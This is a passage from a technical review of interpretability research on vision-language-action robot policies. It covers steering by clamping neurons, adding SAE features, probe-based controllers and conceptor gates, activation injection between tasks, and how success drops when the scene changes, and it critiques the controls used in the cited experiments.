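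The same two checks would work for a robot. If aligning and carrying belong to one continuous quantity, real rollouts should produce activations between the two, and gradually editing the activation from one to the other should gradually change the movement. If they are separate states, few activations should fall between them, and the same edit should make the behaviour switch abruptly.

Different quantities may be represented differently. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that activations for open and closed gripper commands form two clusters on real DROID episodes. This division may come from demonstrations in which people either open or close the gripper, but it doesn't come from an SAE. The paper also finds a subspace for the phase of the task in both π0.5 and MolmoAct2. However, it defines reaching, grasping, transport and placing only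 by how far the gripper is open, so the subspace may partly represent the gripper rather than the phases. Comparing moments with the same gripper opening, such as the start and end of a carry, would help separate the two.

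## Steering a robot by editing its activations

Steering means changing what a robot does by editing its policy's activations as the policy runs, without retraining. It is the most direct way to test whether changing a unit changes one movement and leaves the rest of the task mostly unaffected. Researchers have tried edits on VLAs ranging from switching on whole groups of neurons to computing the smallest shift that moves a probe's output to a target.

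### Clamping neurons named by their nearest words

Häon and colleagues name each fixed vector $w_i$ in the backbone's feed-forward layers by the vocabulary entries it promotes most. For example, one vector in π0-FAST promotes "slow", "slowest" and "calm". They then collect a group $S$ of vectors with related words and set all their strengths $f_i(x)$ to the same value $\alpha$, which shifts the residual stream by

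$$\sum_{i \in S} (\alpha - f_i(x))\, w_i .$$

With $\alpha = 10$, a neuron whose normal strength is 0.5 adds $9.5\,w_i$, while one already at 12 subtracts $2\,w_i$.

In simulation, Häon and colleagues clamped groups of 10 or 20 vectors in OpenVLA at strengths from 2 to 20, with ten rollouts on each of the ten LIBERO-Long tasks. Clamping "fast" groups moved the arm 27.73% further on average than clamping "slow" groups. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so the difference was not always in the expected direction. Because both policies were edited, the 27.73% doesn't show how far either one departed from normal. Häon and colleagues also don't report how often the edited robot completed its task, so some of the extra distance could come from a robot missing the object and wandering.

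Häon and colleagues also tested where in the network an "up" group works best. Groups of vectors from the first half of the layers moved the arm by 0.007 on average, groups from the second half by 0.086, and groups from the whole network by 0.098. The last two results are probably close because the groups overlap. In the example they print of a whole-network group, nine of the ten vectors come from the second half. They measured movement along an axis they call Y, but the vertical axis in LIBERO is usually called z, so it isn't clear that the arm went up.

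The experiments on a real UR5 arm have better controls. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST on 75 demonstrations of carrying a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high height. All 75 had the same instruction, which didn't specify the height. Clamping six "low" vectors at 10 produced the lowest paths, but clamping six "high" vectors produced paths similar to those of the unedited policy.

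Häon and colleagues suggest that the normal path may already count as high. The word lists also reflect meaning imprecisely. One of the six vectors in the "high" group also promotes "low", and two of the six in the "low" group also promote "high", presumably because opposites occur in similar sentences.

Adding "low" before the instruction lowered the path less than the edit did, and clamping six random vectors at 10 made little difference. These controls are useful, but the random one used the same six vectors throughout. Clamping at the same value also doesn't guarantee a shift of the same size, because the vectors differ in length and the neurons differ in how strongly they normally activate.

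In the speed experiment, the policy learned from 120 demonstrations of carrying a toy seal to a plate slowly, quickly or at a medium pace. At every step, Häon and colleagues computed the actions of all the edited versions, but the arm executed only the unedited policy's actions. Every version therefore received the same images, so different images can't explain the differences in their actions. The "slow" edit produced the smallest commanded movements, and the "fast" edit again produced movements similar to the unedited policy's. Because the arm never executed the edited versions' actions, the test can't show whether a slowed robot would still deliver the seal.

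### Adding the direction of one feature

Swann and colleagues steered the robot by adding a multiple of one autoencoder direction $v$ to every token's activation $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$. In their main tests, they edited layer 5 of π0.5's backbone from the tenth time step until the end of the episode. The robot executed five actions between predictions.

Steering with F128, the pre-grasp alignment feature, made the robot approach the target object and hover above it without picking it up. This happened with a bowl in a drawer, a moka pot and the alphabet soup. Steering with F1902, the transport feature, made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the goal. Swann and colleagues tried this with the bowl, a mug and the soup. In the soup task, the arm hit the basket and pushed it out of the way.

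The evidence for each feature covers three tasks and consists of plotted paths and videos rather than counts over many rollouts. Hovering could also plausibly result from general damage, since a disturbed policy may reach the object and then fail to start the grasp. Going to the basket with an empty gripper is harder to explain that way. However, Swann and colleagues observed that π0.5 usually kept pursuing some object or subtask even under strong steering, so purposeful movement alone is weak evidence that an edit targeted the right feature. Counting how often the arm heads for the basket when F1902 is steered, and when other features are steered at the same strength, would settle whether the movement is specific to F1902.

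They did steer with random features, but to compare layers. They took ten random features from each of eight layers, added them with $\alpha = 300$ in five episodes, and measured how far the gripper's path moved. The effect was largest in the first layer of the action expert and fell sharply with depth. Backbone layers had less effect than expert layers at the same depth. The last backbone layer had no effect, because an edit made after that layer cannot reach the expert.

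According to Grant and colleagues, Swann and colleagues also used features to steer which object π0.5 chose on a real DROID arm, while giving the model an empty instruction. The empty instruction makes the test easier because no command competes with the edit.

Khan and colleagues (2025) had already proposed steering VLAs with sparse autoencoders. Their method compares two sets of activations and can change many features at once. According to Grant and colleagues, an autoencoder trained on text steered the gripper of one VLA in simulation, which suggests that some directions from language data remain useful after robot training. But Swann and colleagues point out that Khan and colleagues did not examine whether the features had a recognisable meaning, so the result is stronger evidence that VLAs can be steered than that they contain identifiable units.

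A fixed $\alpha$ works better for steering speed than for steering a phase of a movement, such as transport. Transport should end when the can is above the basket, but an edit that continues until the end of the episode keeps pushing the robot towards transport. *SteerAct* (2026) therefore adjusts the edit's strength at each decision. It compares the feature's recent activity with its activity in successful and failed rollouts, and makes no edit if the recent activity provides too little evidence for the comparison.

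### Why adding a vector can work where rescaling barely does

Jin and colleagues suppressed features in π0.5's backbone and saw almost no loss of success, yet adding F128 or F1902 in the same part of the network visibly changed the behaviour. Much of the difference arises because multiplying a feature's strength $z$ by $s$ adds $(s-1)\,z\,v$ to the activation, so the size of the edit depends on $z$. Suppose the transport feature has a strength of 5 during a carry and 0 before the grasp. Suppressing it ($s = 0$) subtracts $5v$ during the carry, and doubling it ($s = 2$) adds $5v$, but neither edit changes anything before the grasp. Adding $\alpha v$ with $\alpha = 100$ shifts the activation by $100v$ at both times, which is 20 times as much as either of the other edits during the carry. Of the three edits, only adding the vector can therefore make the robot head for the basket too early.

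Redundancy may widen the gap. If several features hold the same information, the policy can work without one of them, but a large added vector can outweigh them all.

Successful steering doesn't show that the policy normally uses the feature. A strong push may move the activation far outside its usual range, where later layers respond in ways that never occur in an ordinary rollout. Researchers could test whether the policy uses F1902 by measuring how strong it becomes during normal carries, adding only that amount before the grasp, and then increasing it gradually. If the robot skips the grasp at the natural strength, the feature probably influences the choice of phase. If the robot skips it only at 20 times that strength, the direction can still be used to steer the robot but may have little to do with how the policy ordinarily decides to carry.

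### The smallest shift that reaches a target

Buurmeijer and colleagues designed a controller that chooses the strength of its edit based on the current activation. A linear probe estimates a quantity such as the gripper's height as $r = w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the average activation over all tokens. The user sets an allowed range for $r$, and the controller searches for the shortest edit vector $u$ that brings $r$ into that range.

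Any shift consists of a part along $w$ and a part perpendicular to $w$. The perpendicular part makes the shift longer without changing the reading, so the shortest solution has none, and $u = c\,w$ for some number $c$. This changes the reading by $c \lVert w \rVert^2$. Moving it from $r$ to a target $t$ therefore requires

$$u = \frac{t - r}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

If the reading is above the range, $t$ is the top of the range; if it is below, $t$ is the bottom. If the reading is in the range, the controller does nothing. This matches Buurmeijer and colleagues' solution.

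The probe from the earlier worked example had $w = (4, 0.8)$ and $b = 11$, and its output for the activation (1, −0.5) was a height of 14.6 cm. To lower the output to 10 cm, the controller must change it by −4.6. Since $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 16.64$, the shift is −4.6/16.64 times $w$, or about (−1.106, −0.221). The new activation is (−0.106, −0.721), and the probe's output is 4 × (−0.106) + 0.8 × (−0.721) + 11 = 10.0 cm. The shift has a length of 1.13, compared with 1.15 for changing only the first coordinate and 5.75 for changing only the second.

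The controller adds $u$ to every token. Buurmeijer and colleagues prove that, of all the changes that move the average by $u$, this one has the smallest total squared size. For example, to shift the average of two tokens by 1, adding 1 to both gives a total squared size of 2, while adding 2 to only one gives 4.

A fixed vector would shift every reading by the same amount. For readings of 9, 12 and 15 cm and a limit of 10 cm, a shift of −2 cm gives 7, 10 and 13 cm, which brings the mean to the limit but leaves one reading above it. The controller lowers only the readings above the limit, giving 9, 10 and 10 cm. It guarantees that the probe's output stays within the limit, but the robot itself does so only if the policy's later computation depends on the direction the probe found.

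Buurmeijer and colleagues checked this dependence by adding multiples of $w$ to the activations of one backbone layer at a time in π0 and π0-FAST. On average over 50 LIBERO episodes, larger multiples changed all six position and rotation commands more. The gripper command responded less regularly. Later layers were less sensitive, possibly because their activations have larger norms, so a shift of the same size is relatively smaller.

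They then ran π0.5 in closed loop with a limit on how high the robot lifted an object while carrying it, either a maximum of 10 cm or a minimum of 20 cm. Over 100 rollouts, the robot met the limit much more often with the controller than without any edit, and task success stayed high. Changing the instruction had hardly any effect. Sampling up to 100 action chunks and choosing one that met the limit worked less than 10% of the time. Editing the word-named neurons of Häon and colleagues kept the robot under the maximum in about 74% of rollouts but above the minimum in none, which fits their own finding that "low" worked and "high" did not.

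Clipping the commanded movement also worked well, although the minimum lift needed a 4 cm safety margin. An engineer who only wants to limit height therefore has little reason to edit activations. Steering is more useful for preferences that are hard to express as a limit on coordinates, such as how to hold a mug. The table shows how often the robot did what Buurmeijer and colleagues wanted, in 100 simulated rollouts for the bottle and 50 real ones for each of the others.

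| Desired behaviour | Unedited | Changed instruction | Word-named neurons | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana over a fork for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl over a plastic one for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The robot grasped the mug in every trial with every method, so the edit changed the kind of grasp without preventing the robot from grasping. For the blender and the oven, success meant only that the robot handled the object it had chosen. Buurmeijer and colleagues did not test whether it finished the task. They also warn that the method doesn't guarantee safety. Even 50 successes out of 50 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%.

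The controller computes its shift from a simple formula and adds about 1% to the computing time. The harder part is the probe, which needs labelled rollouts from the same task. Buurmeijer and colleagues trained the hardware probes on the 50 unedited rollouts, and for the mug only seven of those contained a handle grasp. A probe trained on so few examples could have learned something that coincided with the handle grasps, such as an approach from a particular side. That approach may well be enough to produce a handle grasp in this scene, but it might not work for a mug turned the other way. They did not compare the probe's direction with random ones, and the published tests don't show whether a probe trained on one mug works for another.

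### Gating a layer towards successful rollouts

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, don't target a particular movement. They collect successful and failed rollouts of a task and edit one layer of the action expert so that its activations vary more as they do in the successes. For each group of rollouts, they measure how much the activations vary in every direction. A matrix called a conceptor then keeps a share

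$$\mu = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + a^{-2}}$$

of a direction with variance $\lambda$. The setting $a$ determines how much variance a direction needs to pass through. With $a = 1$, a direction with variance 9 keeps 0.9 of its size and one with variance 1 keeps 0.5.

The method combines the two conceptors to favour directions that vary in successful rollouts and not in failed ones. If a direction keeps a share $p$ under the success conceptor and $q$ under the failure conceptor, and the two conceptors have the same axes, the combined share is

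$$c = \frac{1}{1/p + 1/(1-q) - 1} .$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$, this gives $c = 0.47$. If the direction varies equally in both groups, with $p = q = 0.9$, it gives only $c = 0.10$. The gate then multiplies the activation's component along that direction by $(1 - \beta) + \beta c$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the edit. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factors for the two cases are 0.74 and 0.55.

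The gate therefore changes the relative size of the two directions by shrinking both, and never adds anything. Miao and colleagues also subtract the average activation before measuring the variance, so the gate doesn't store where successful activations lie on average. They still report that steered activations moved closer to that region.

For each task, they fitted the gate and chose its settings on 15 rollouts, then tested it on new ones. The table shows average success rates. "Fine-tuned" means ordinary retraining on the same rollouts. "Mean difference" adds a single vector, the average difference between activations from successful and failed rollouts. The SAE baseline follows Khan and colleagues. The last column shows results for a gate that uses only the successful rollouts.

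| Policy and benchmark | Unedited | Fine-tuned | Mean difference | SAE | Gate | Successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43% | 40% | 47% | 60% | 76% | 63% |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 69% | 53% | 79% | 77% | 94% | 81% |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld | 71% | 76% | 71% | 79% | 82% | 81% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 31% | 42% | 49% | 55% | 56% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 50% | 62% | 69% | 75% | 73% |
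| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | – | 36% | 42% | 45% | 39% |

The gate did better than the other edits in every row of the table. On LIBERO-10, a version with a separate gate for each of the expert's denoising steps reached 80% success. Miao and colleagues state that using the failures helps consistently, but on RoboCasa the two VLAs did about as well without them. On a real DROID arm, the gate raised the success rate by an average of 40 percentage points over three tasks, with 15 trials per task.

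Miao and colleagues used early training checkpoints on LIBERO and MetaWorld because fully trained VLAs rarely fail there. The 43% is therefore the score of an unfinished policy, and the gate may partly replace training that the policy would have received anyway. On RoboCasa, they used fully trained versions of GR00T and Diffusion Policy, which gained 16 and 13 points. For π0.5 on MetaWorld, their text gives a rise from 57% to 82%, but their table of ten tasks gives the rise from 69% to 94% shown above.

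The number of test rollouts is also uncertain. Miao and colleagues report 30 per task, but nearly all the rates they list for the unedited and gated π0.5 on LIBERO are multiples of 1/15, which fits 15 better. With either number, the average gain of 33 points is much larger than the sampling error.

Miao and colleagues attribute the gate's advantage over the mean difference to its use of several directions. In π0.5's expert, the directions that separate success from failure make up about 1% of the 1,024 dimensions, or roughly ten, and a single vector can cover only one of them. But the gate also multiplies the other 99% of directions, which don't separate success from failure, by about $1 - \beta$. This makes the earlier layers' output smaller relative to what later layers add. Multiplying the whole activation by $1 - \beta$, or building a gate from ten random directions, would show how much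 of the gain comes from this shrinkage.

A gate fitted on one task sometimes helped with another. Miao and colleagues found that this happened more often when the two tasks' failures varied in similar directions, with correlations of 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa. The size of the benefit is unclear because some reported gains are impossible. For example, they list a gain of 80 points on a task where the unedited policy succeeded in 60% of rollouts. They may have measured these gains against a different baseline.

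Even if the transfer results hold up, the gate reveals little about motion primitives, because it improves the whole task without showing which movement improved. Making every grasp slightly steadier could raise the success rate as much as correcting the final placement.

### What a fair steering test needs

A random edit should have less effect than the chosen one when both shift the activation by the same length. For unit-length directions from an autoencoder, using the same $\alpha$ is enough to match the lengths. For clamped neurons, researchers have to add up the shifts from all the neurons and scale the random edit to the length of that sum.

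A random direction is a weak control for a steering experiment. In 2,048 dimensions, it typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given direction, so adding it barely changes a probe's output. Better controls use directions that the network is likely to respond to, such as other features from the same autoencoder or the weights of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Experiments that use random directions need several, since any one may be unusually harmless or harmful.

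*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) steers a robot navigation policy towards reasoning before it acts. Across four settings, the chosen vector made the policy reason in 20 to 100% of cases, compared with at most 3% for a random vector. In the real-world trials, an operator switched on the edit after the policy had failed, and the robot recovered from 59.3% of the failures. This result is harder to interpret because any disturbance might free a robot that is stuck in a loop, and the trials did not test a random vector at the same moment.

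Researchers should also try to get the same change by rewriting the instruction, which takes almost no effort. In the mug experiment, this alone raised handle grasps from 14% to 46%, so the controller's 74% is a gain of 60 points over the unedited policy but only 28 points over a changed instruction. Comparisons with other methods should also be fair. In language models, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that steering with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) matched a fine-tuning baseline once the researchers changed how they labelled the features. The weaker results of the SAE baseline in Miao and colleagues' table may likewise reflect how they selected features more than what SAEs can do.

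The test should report task success along with the intended change. A robot that drops the soup and stops has kept its gripper below 10 cm as intended, but it has failed the task. For a candidate motion primitive, the test should also report success for each phase. If an edit to "carry" works as intended, the reach and the grasp should remain as reliable as before.

Finally, researchers should test each edit at more than one strength. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) summarises the effect of an edit on a language model by the slope of the behaviour plotted against strength. If strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3 gave carrying heights of 20, 17, 14 and 11 cm, the slope would be −3 cm per unit of strength. For a robot, the plot should also include the success rate, because an edit that lowers the path smoothly may suddenly cause collisions at strength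 3. Researchers should choose the strength and the layer on one set of rollouts and measure the effect on another, as Miao and colleagues did. Otherwise, if they try many combinations, some will look good by chance.

An edit could pass all these tests and still depend on the training layout. When editing F1902 moved the arm to the basket, the basket was in its usual place, so the feature could have encoded either the basket or a fixed point on the table. Repeating the edit after moving the basket would show which.

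## Moving activations into a different scene

Many policies that succeed in more than 90% of rollouts on LIBERO fail when somebody moves the objects. This may be because they have learned paths to fixed places on the table and use the camera image mainly to choose one of them. To test this, Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task and wrote them into the same policy during another, a method they call activation injection.

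### How much success drops when the scene changes

LIBERO tests a policy on the tasks it was trained on, with the objects in almost the same places. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces larger changes. When the objects' positions changed, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and π0.5's best result was a 38% success rate on LIBERO-Goal. A separate test moved the target object progressively farther. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond about 0.2 units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. The paper doesn't define the unit. If it is a metre, as in many robot simulators, the policies tolerated more than the few centimetres that people often quote.

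Some of the failures look like replayed paths. In a task that involves putting a bottle of salad dressing in the basket, Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle, and the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup in the scene instead, the arm picked up the soup. These are illustrations rather than counts over many rollouts.

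*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates for five of the policies, including UniVLA, another VLA.

| Policy | Original | Changed layout | Changed camera | Changed starting pose of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 31.6% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 77.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 70.4% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
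| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 70.3% | 66.4% | 24.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 34.3% | 4.3% | 50.3% |

Moving the camera or the arm usually lowered success more than changing the layout did. But the layout column combines adding objects to the table with moving the target. The extra objects hardly affected several of the policies, so the column understates the effect of moving the target, which lowered success significantly.

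More varied training helps with some of these changes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 68.7% to 77.6% under layout changes.

Newer policies do much better overall. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an average of 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for a policy that also models how the scene will change, and 85.7% for π0.5. The new policy succeeded in 96.2% of rollouts with a changed starting pose, although it was fine-tuned only on the official LIBERO demonstrations. Large rearrangements of the objects remain unsolved. π0.5 can have a high average on LIBERO-Plus and still do poorly on LIBERO-PRO because object positions are only one part of LIBERO-Plus.

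### Recording one task and injecting it into another

Suppose the recorded task is to put soup in a basket, and the current task is to put a bowl on a plate in another scene. Grant and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They run the recorded task successfully and store the output of the chosen layers at every time step.
2. They start the current task, with its own scene, camera images and instruction.
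3. At every time step $t$, they replace the activations at each chosen layer $\ell$ with the stored ones, $h_t^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_t^{\text{rec},(\ell)}$, and let the rest of the network run.
4. The arm executes the resulting movement, and they compare it with the movements from unedited rollouts of both tasks.

In π0.5, the recorded activations replace those in layers 16 and 17, the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 action positions. If the current rollout lasts longer than the recording, the policy runs without edits for the remaining steps.

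Grant and colleagues reason that if the stored activations represent the task as a concept, the policy should apply it to the new scene, but if they represent coordinates, the arm should follow the old path. They found that the arm followed the old path, and they conclude that the policy has a "coordinate-bound motor program", a path tied to fixed places in the workspace.

### The override rate and its ties

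To measure whose path the arm follows, they compare the direction of each injected action $a_t$ with the actions from the two unedited rollouts:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^{\text{rec}}) - \cos(a_t, a_t^{\text{cur}}).$$

A positive value means that the action is closer to the recorded task. The override rate leaves out steps where the two similarities differ by at most $\tau = 0.05$:

$$\mathrm{OR} = \Pr\big[\Delta_t > \tau \;\big|\; |\Delta_t| > \tau\big].$$

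The override rate excludes ties, so it is 100% if four steps out of ten clearly favour the recorded task and the other six are ties. Grant and colleagues therefore also report the share of all steps with $\Delta_t > 0$. The last column below uses a different measure, which compares the gripper's velocity instead of the policy's commands.

| Policy | Completes current task | Override, ties excluded | Override, ties included | Gripper velocity, ties included |
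|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% | – |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% | 52.8% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% | – |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% | – | 6.7% |

Ties hardly matter for π0.5, where they make up 0.3% of steps. For X-VLA they make up 60%, so its 99.8% override rate applies only to the other 40%. On the WidowX arm, X-VLA's override rate was only 54.2%.

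GR00T's result depends on the tasks and the measure. Its override rate was 85.6% on LIBERO-Goal, 52.2% on LIBERO-Object and 33.3% on the long tasks. When movement was measured by gripper velocity, only 6.7% of it was closer to the recording. Injection reliably stopped GR00T from doing the current task, but it often didn't make the arm follow the recorded path.

SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two experiments, 78.6% for injecting into the action expert and 25.6% for injecting into the backbone. Grant and colleagues attribute the low average to the way SmolVLA alternates between the two networks. But as in their autoencoder tests, they replaced only SmolVLA's feed-forward output. This weaker edit could explain the low rate just as well, so we can't conclude from the table whether SmolVLA stores movements differently from π0.5.

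### Injection on a real UR10e arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They fine-tuned the policy on 335 demonstrations of seven table-top tasks, and it succeeded in 160 of 210 unedited rollouts. They ran the injection test on two tasks, stacking a grey block on a blue one and putting a plush toy in a bowl. The table shows how often the robot performed the recorded task instead of the one in its instruction.

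| Condition | Block recording, toy instruction | Toy recording, block instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the second column, the arm always reached for the toy first. The eight remaining trials went wrong only after the arm failed to grasp its soft material.

They then moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 cm and injected the recorded activations. In all 50 trials the arm went to the object's original position. The gripper closed on nothing, or grasped another block if one was there. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order. With the recorded task's instruction and no injection, the policy reached the object in its new position.

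This last result matters most for deciding what the policy has learned. If π0.5 could only follow a stored path to the old position, it would have gone there without the edit too. Grant and colleagues therefore attribute the fixed coordinates to the injected program, so their broader claim that the policy is bound to coordinates needs other evidence.

### Why this injection forces a replay

Layer 17 is the last layer of π0.5's expert, so once its output is replaced at every action position, the current image and instruction can no longer affect the movement, whatever the policy represents in earlier layers.

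The flow-matching procedure shows this exactly. In the recording, the expert's ten steps led from the noise $\omega_{\text{rec}}$ to the action chunk $A_{\text{rec}}$, so together they added $A_{\text{rec}} - \omega_{\text{rec}}$. Injection repeats the same steps from new noise:

$$A_{\text{inj}} = \omega_{\text{new}} + (A_{\text{rec}} - \omega_{\text{rec}}) = A_{\text{rec}} + (\omega_{\text{new}} - \omega_{\text{rec}}).$$

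Suppose a recorded sideways command of 0.5 started from noise of 0.2. The ten steps added 0.3, so starting from −0.4 they give −0.1, regardless of the scene.

Grant and colleagues give the same equation and confirm it in simulation. Reusing the recorded noise reproduced the recorded action exactly, while new noise produced errors of 2.18 and 3.73 in two trials, for an action of length 1.03. They therefore reused the recorded noise on the real arm, but not in the main simulated experiments. The override rate in those experiments was still high, probably because the noise has no preferred direction and averages out over an episode.

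A policy that located every object afresh would produce the same result under this injection. It still has to convert the soup's location into motor commands, and injecting activations recorded at that final stage can reproduce the commands in any scene. The displaced-object test on the UR10e has the same limitation, because replaying recorded motor commands would also have sent the robot to the old position 50 times out of 50.

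The simulated test doesn't show that the replayed commands refer to absolute coordinates either. On LIBERO, π0.5 outputs changes in position, so replaying them from the same starting pose leads to the same place whether the network stores a destination or only a series of movements. Starting the arm 5 cm further left would distinguish the two, because a series of movements would then end 5 cm further left, while a stored destination would stay where it was. Grant and colleagues acknowledge a related ambiguity, that the coordinates might be relative to the scene. They suggest shifting the whole simulated world to find out, but haven't done so.

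### What the controls rule out

The random-direction control tests whether any strong disturbance would push the arm onto a familiar path. Grant and colleagues replaced the activations at the same two layers of π0.5 with random vectors of the same length. The movement was closer to the recorded task in 45.5% of 200 rollouts, about what chance would give. The recorded activations therefore contain information specific to the recorded movement, as we would expect in the last layer of any working policy.

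The injected activations are unusual, but that alone can't explain the replay. At layer 16, their average distance from normal activations was 46.9, compared with 18.0 for activations from ordinary rollouts, on a scale that accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. Random vectors were at least as far away but didn't cause a replay.

Another control shuffles the recording's steps. All 54 rollouts counted as overridden when the steps were in their original order, and 87% still did after shuffling. An arm that executes the movements of a carry in random order isn't following the recorded path, so a high override rate doesn't prove that an arm is following the path. It may only mean that the commands point in the recording's usual direction.

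Comparing whole paths is more convincing. Dynamic time warping stretches one path in time to match another as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. By this measure, the injected path was closer to the recorded task in 90.7% of rollouts on LIBERO-Goal and 86.4% on LIBERO-Spatial, but in only 45.8% of 24 rollouts on the long tasks. Grant and colleagues attribute the low figure to rollouts that ended early.

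They also tried weaker injections that leave the current scene some influence, using the blend $(1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{live}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{rec}}$ at both layers. The second blend acts on the result of the first, so the recording's share of the output is larger than $\alpha$. If the last layer mostly passes on its input, the share is about $1-(1-\alpha)^2$, as shown in the second column below.

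| $\alpha$ | Approximate share of the recording | Follows recorded task | Completes current task | Similarity to recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 0.360 |
| 0.25 | 44% | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 | 0.705 |
| 0.75 | 94% | 35 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 0.604 |
| 1 | 100% | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 | 0.551 |

Grant and colleagues conclude that injection biases the movement gradually instead of switching on a whole program. The numbers fit an even simpler explanation, that the arm follows whichever movement has more weight. The similarity falls again above $\alpha = 0.5$, possibly because a nearly complete overwrite stops the expert from correcting its random noise.

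Policies were overridden in all 54 rollouts whether they were fine-tuned on 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations. Grant and colleagues take this to mean that a shortage of demonstrations doesn't cause the binding to coordinates. But if overwriting the last layer forces a replay, the override rate would stay at 100% for any competent policy, however it was trained.

A smaller edit at layer 17 is also hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues injected only the 20 of 1,024 dimensions that best distinguish four of the tasks. The robot usually still completed its current task, which they take as evidence that the expert represents goals separately from movements. However, injecting 15 dimensions linked to movement gave the same result, so both edits may have been too small to change the outcome.

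Late activations in π0.5's expert carry a specific movement, which the arm can execute without the original scene. This is useful for replaying or blocking a movement, but it doesn't show that the policy normally retrieves a fixed path.

### Edits that leave the policy able to see

Injecting a goal early in the network is a better test, because the later layers can still combine it with the current image. Grant and colleagues did this on LIBERO-Goal tasks. They replaced the instruction with filler words and added a single direction at layer 2 of π0.5's backbone. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 rollouts, compared with 6 of 150 with a random direction and 139 of 150 with the real instruction. A similar edit in GR00T worked in 93 of 100 rollouts.

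These edits came from rollouts in the same scene, so they don't show what happens when the object moves. The experiments with block-sparse featurizers in MolmoAct2 come closer to testing this, because both objects had new positions in every trial. Edits at the noun still redirected the arm to another object, so in that policy, at least, an activation can specify a target without fixing the path to it. Recording π0.5's early activations, moving the object and then injecting those activations would test the same thing in the policy that Grant and colleagues studied.

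### Stored paths and lookup tables

The best evidence for stored paths comes from unedited policies. The arm reached for the missing salad dressing without any injected activations. Grant and colleagues also found that, on one LIBERO-10 task, π0.5 failed in all 25 rollouts for one range of starting layouts but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 for the neighbouring ranges. X-VLA and SmolVLA failed on the same range, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 23 of 25. This pattern suggests that success depends on the exact layout, but doesn't show why.

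Some researchers describe diffusion policies, which generate movements by gradually removing noise, as lookup tables. They say the policy finds the training image most similar to the current one and outputs the actions that went with it. This account of how the policy chooses a movement is compatible with Grant and colleagues' claim about what the movement refers to, because a policy could look up a path to fixed coordinates.

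A lookup table would explain the missing-bottle result well, because the rest of the image still resembles the training scene. It would explain the UR10e policy's success in reaching displaced objects less well, unless that policy's demonstrations included similar positions. A table with enough entries could also look like general skill. To tell them apart, researchers could train a policy with the soup at 10 cm and 20 cm from the edge of the table and test it at 15 cm. A lookup table would send the arm to one of the two training positions, while a policy that had learned the relation between image and movement would reach to 15 cm. Injecting activations into the last layer can't distinguish between these cases.

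### Success with empty, wrong and negated instructions

If the scene selects the path, the instruction should matter only when the scene allows several tasks. Grant and colleagues tested this by changing the instruction and counting how often the robot still completed the original task. A high score with a wrong instruction means the robot ignored the change. The last two rows use MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark.

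| Policy and tasks | Correct | Empty | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 91.0% | 31.6% | – |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% | – |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Spatial | 91.0% | 55.0% | – |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 86.4% | 56.6% | – |
| X-VLA, LIBERO-Object | 100% | 60% | 60–90% |
| X-VLA, LIBERO-Goal | 94% | 10% | 4–10% |
| GR00T, LIBERO-Object | 93% | 70% | 50% |
| GR00T, LIBERO-Goal | 97% | 0% | 0% |
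| SmolVLA, LIBERO-Object | 89.2% | 0% | – |
| SmolVLA, MetaWorld easy | 85% | 82% | – |
| SmolVLA, MetaWorld hard | 62% | 41% | – |

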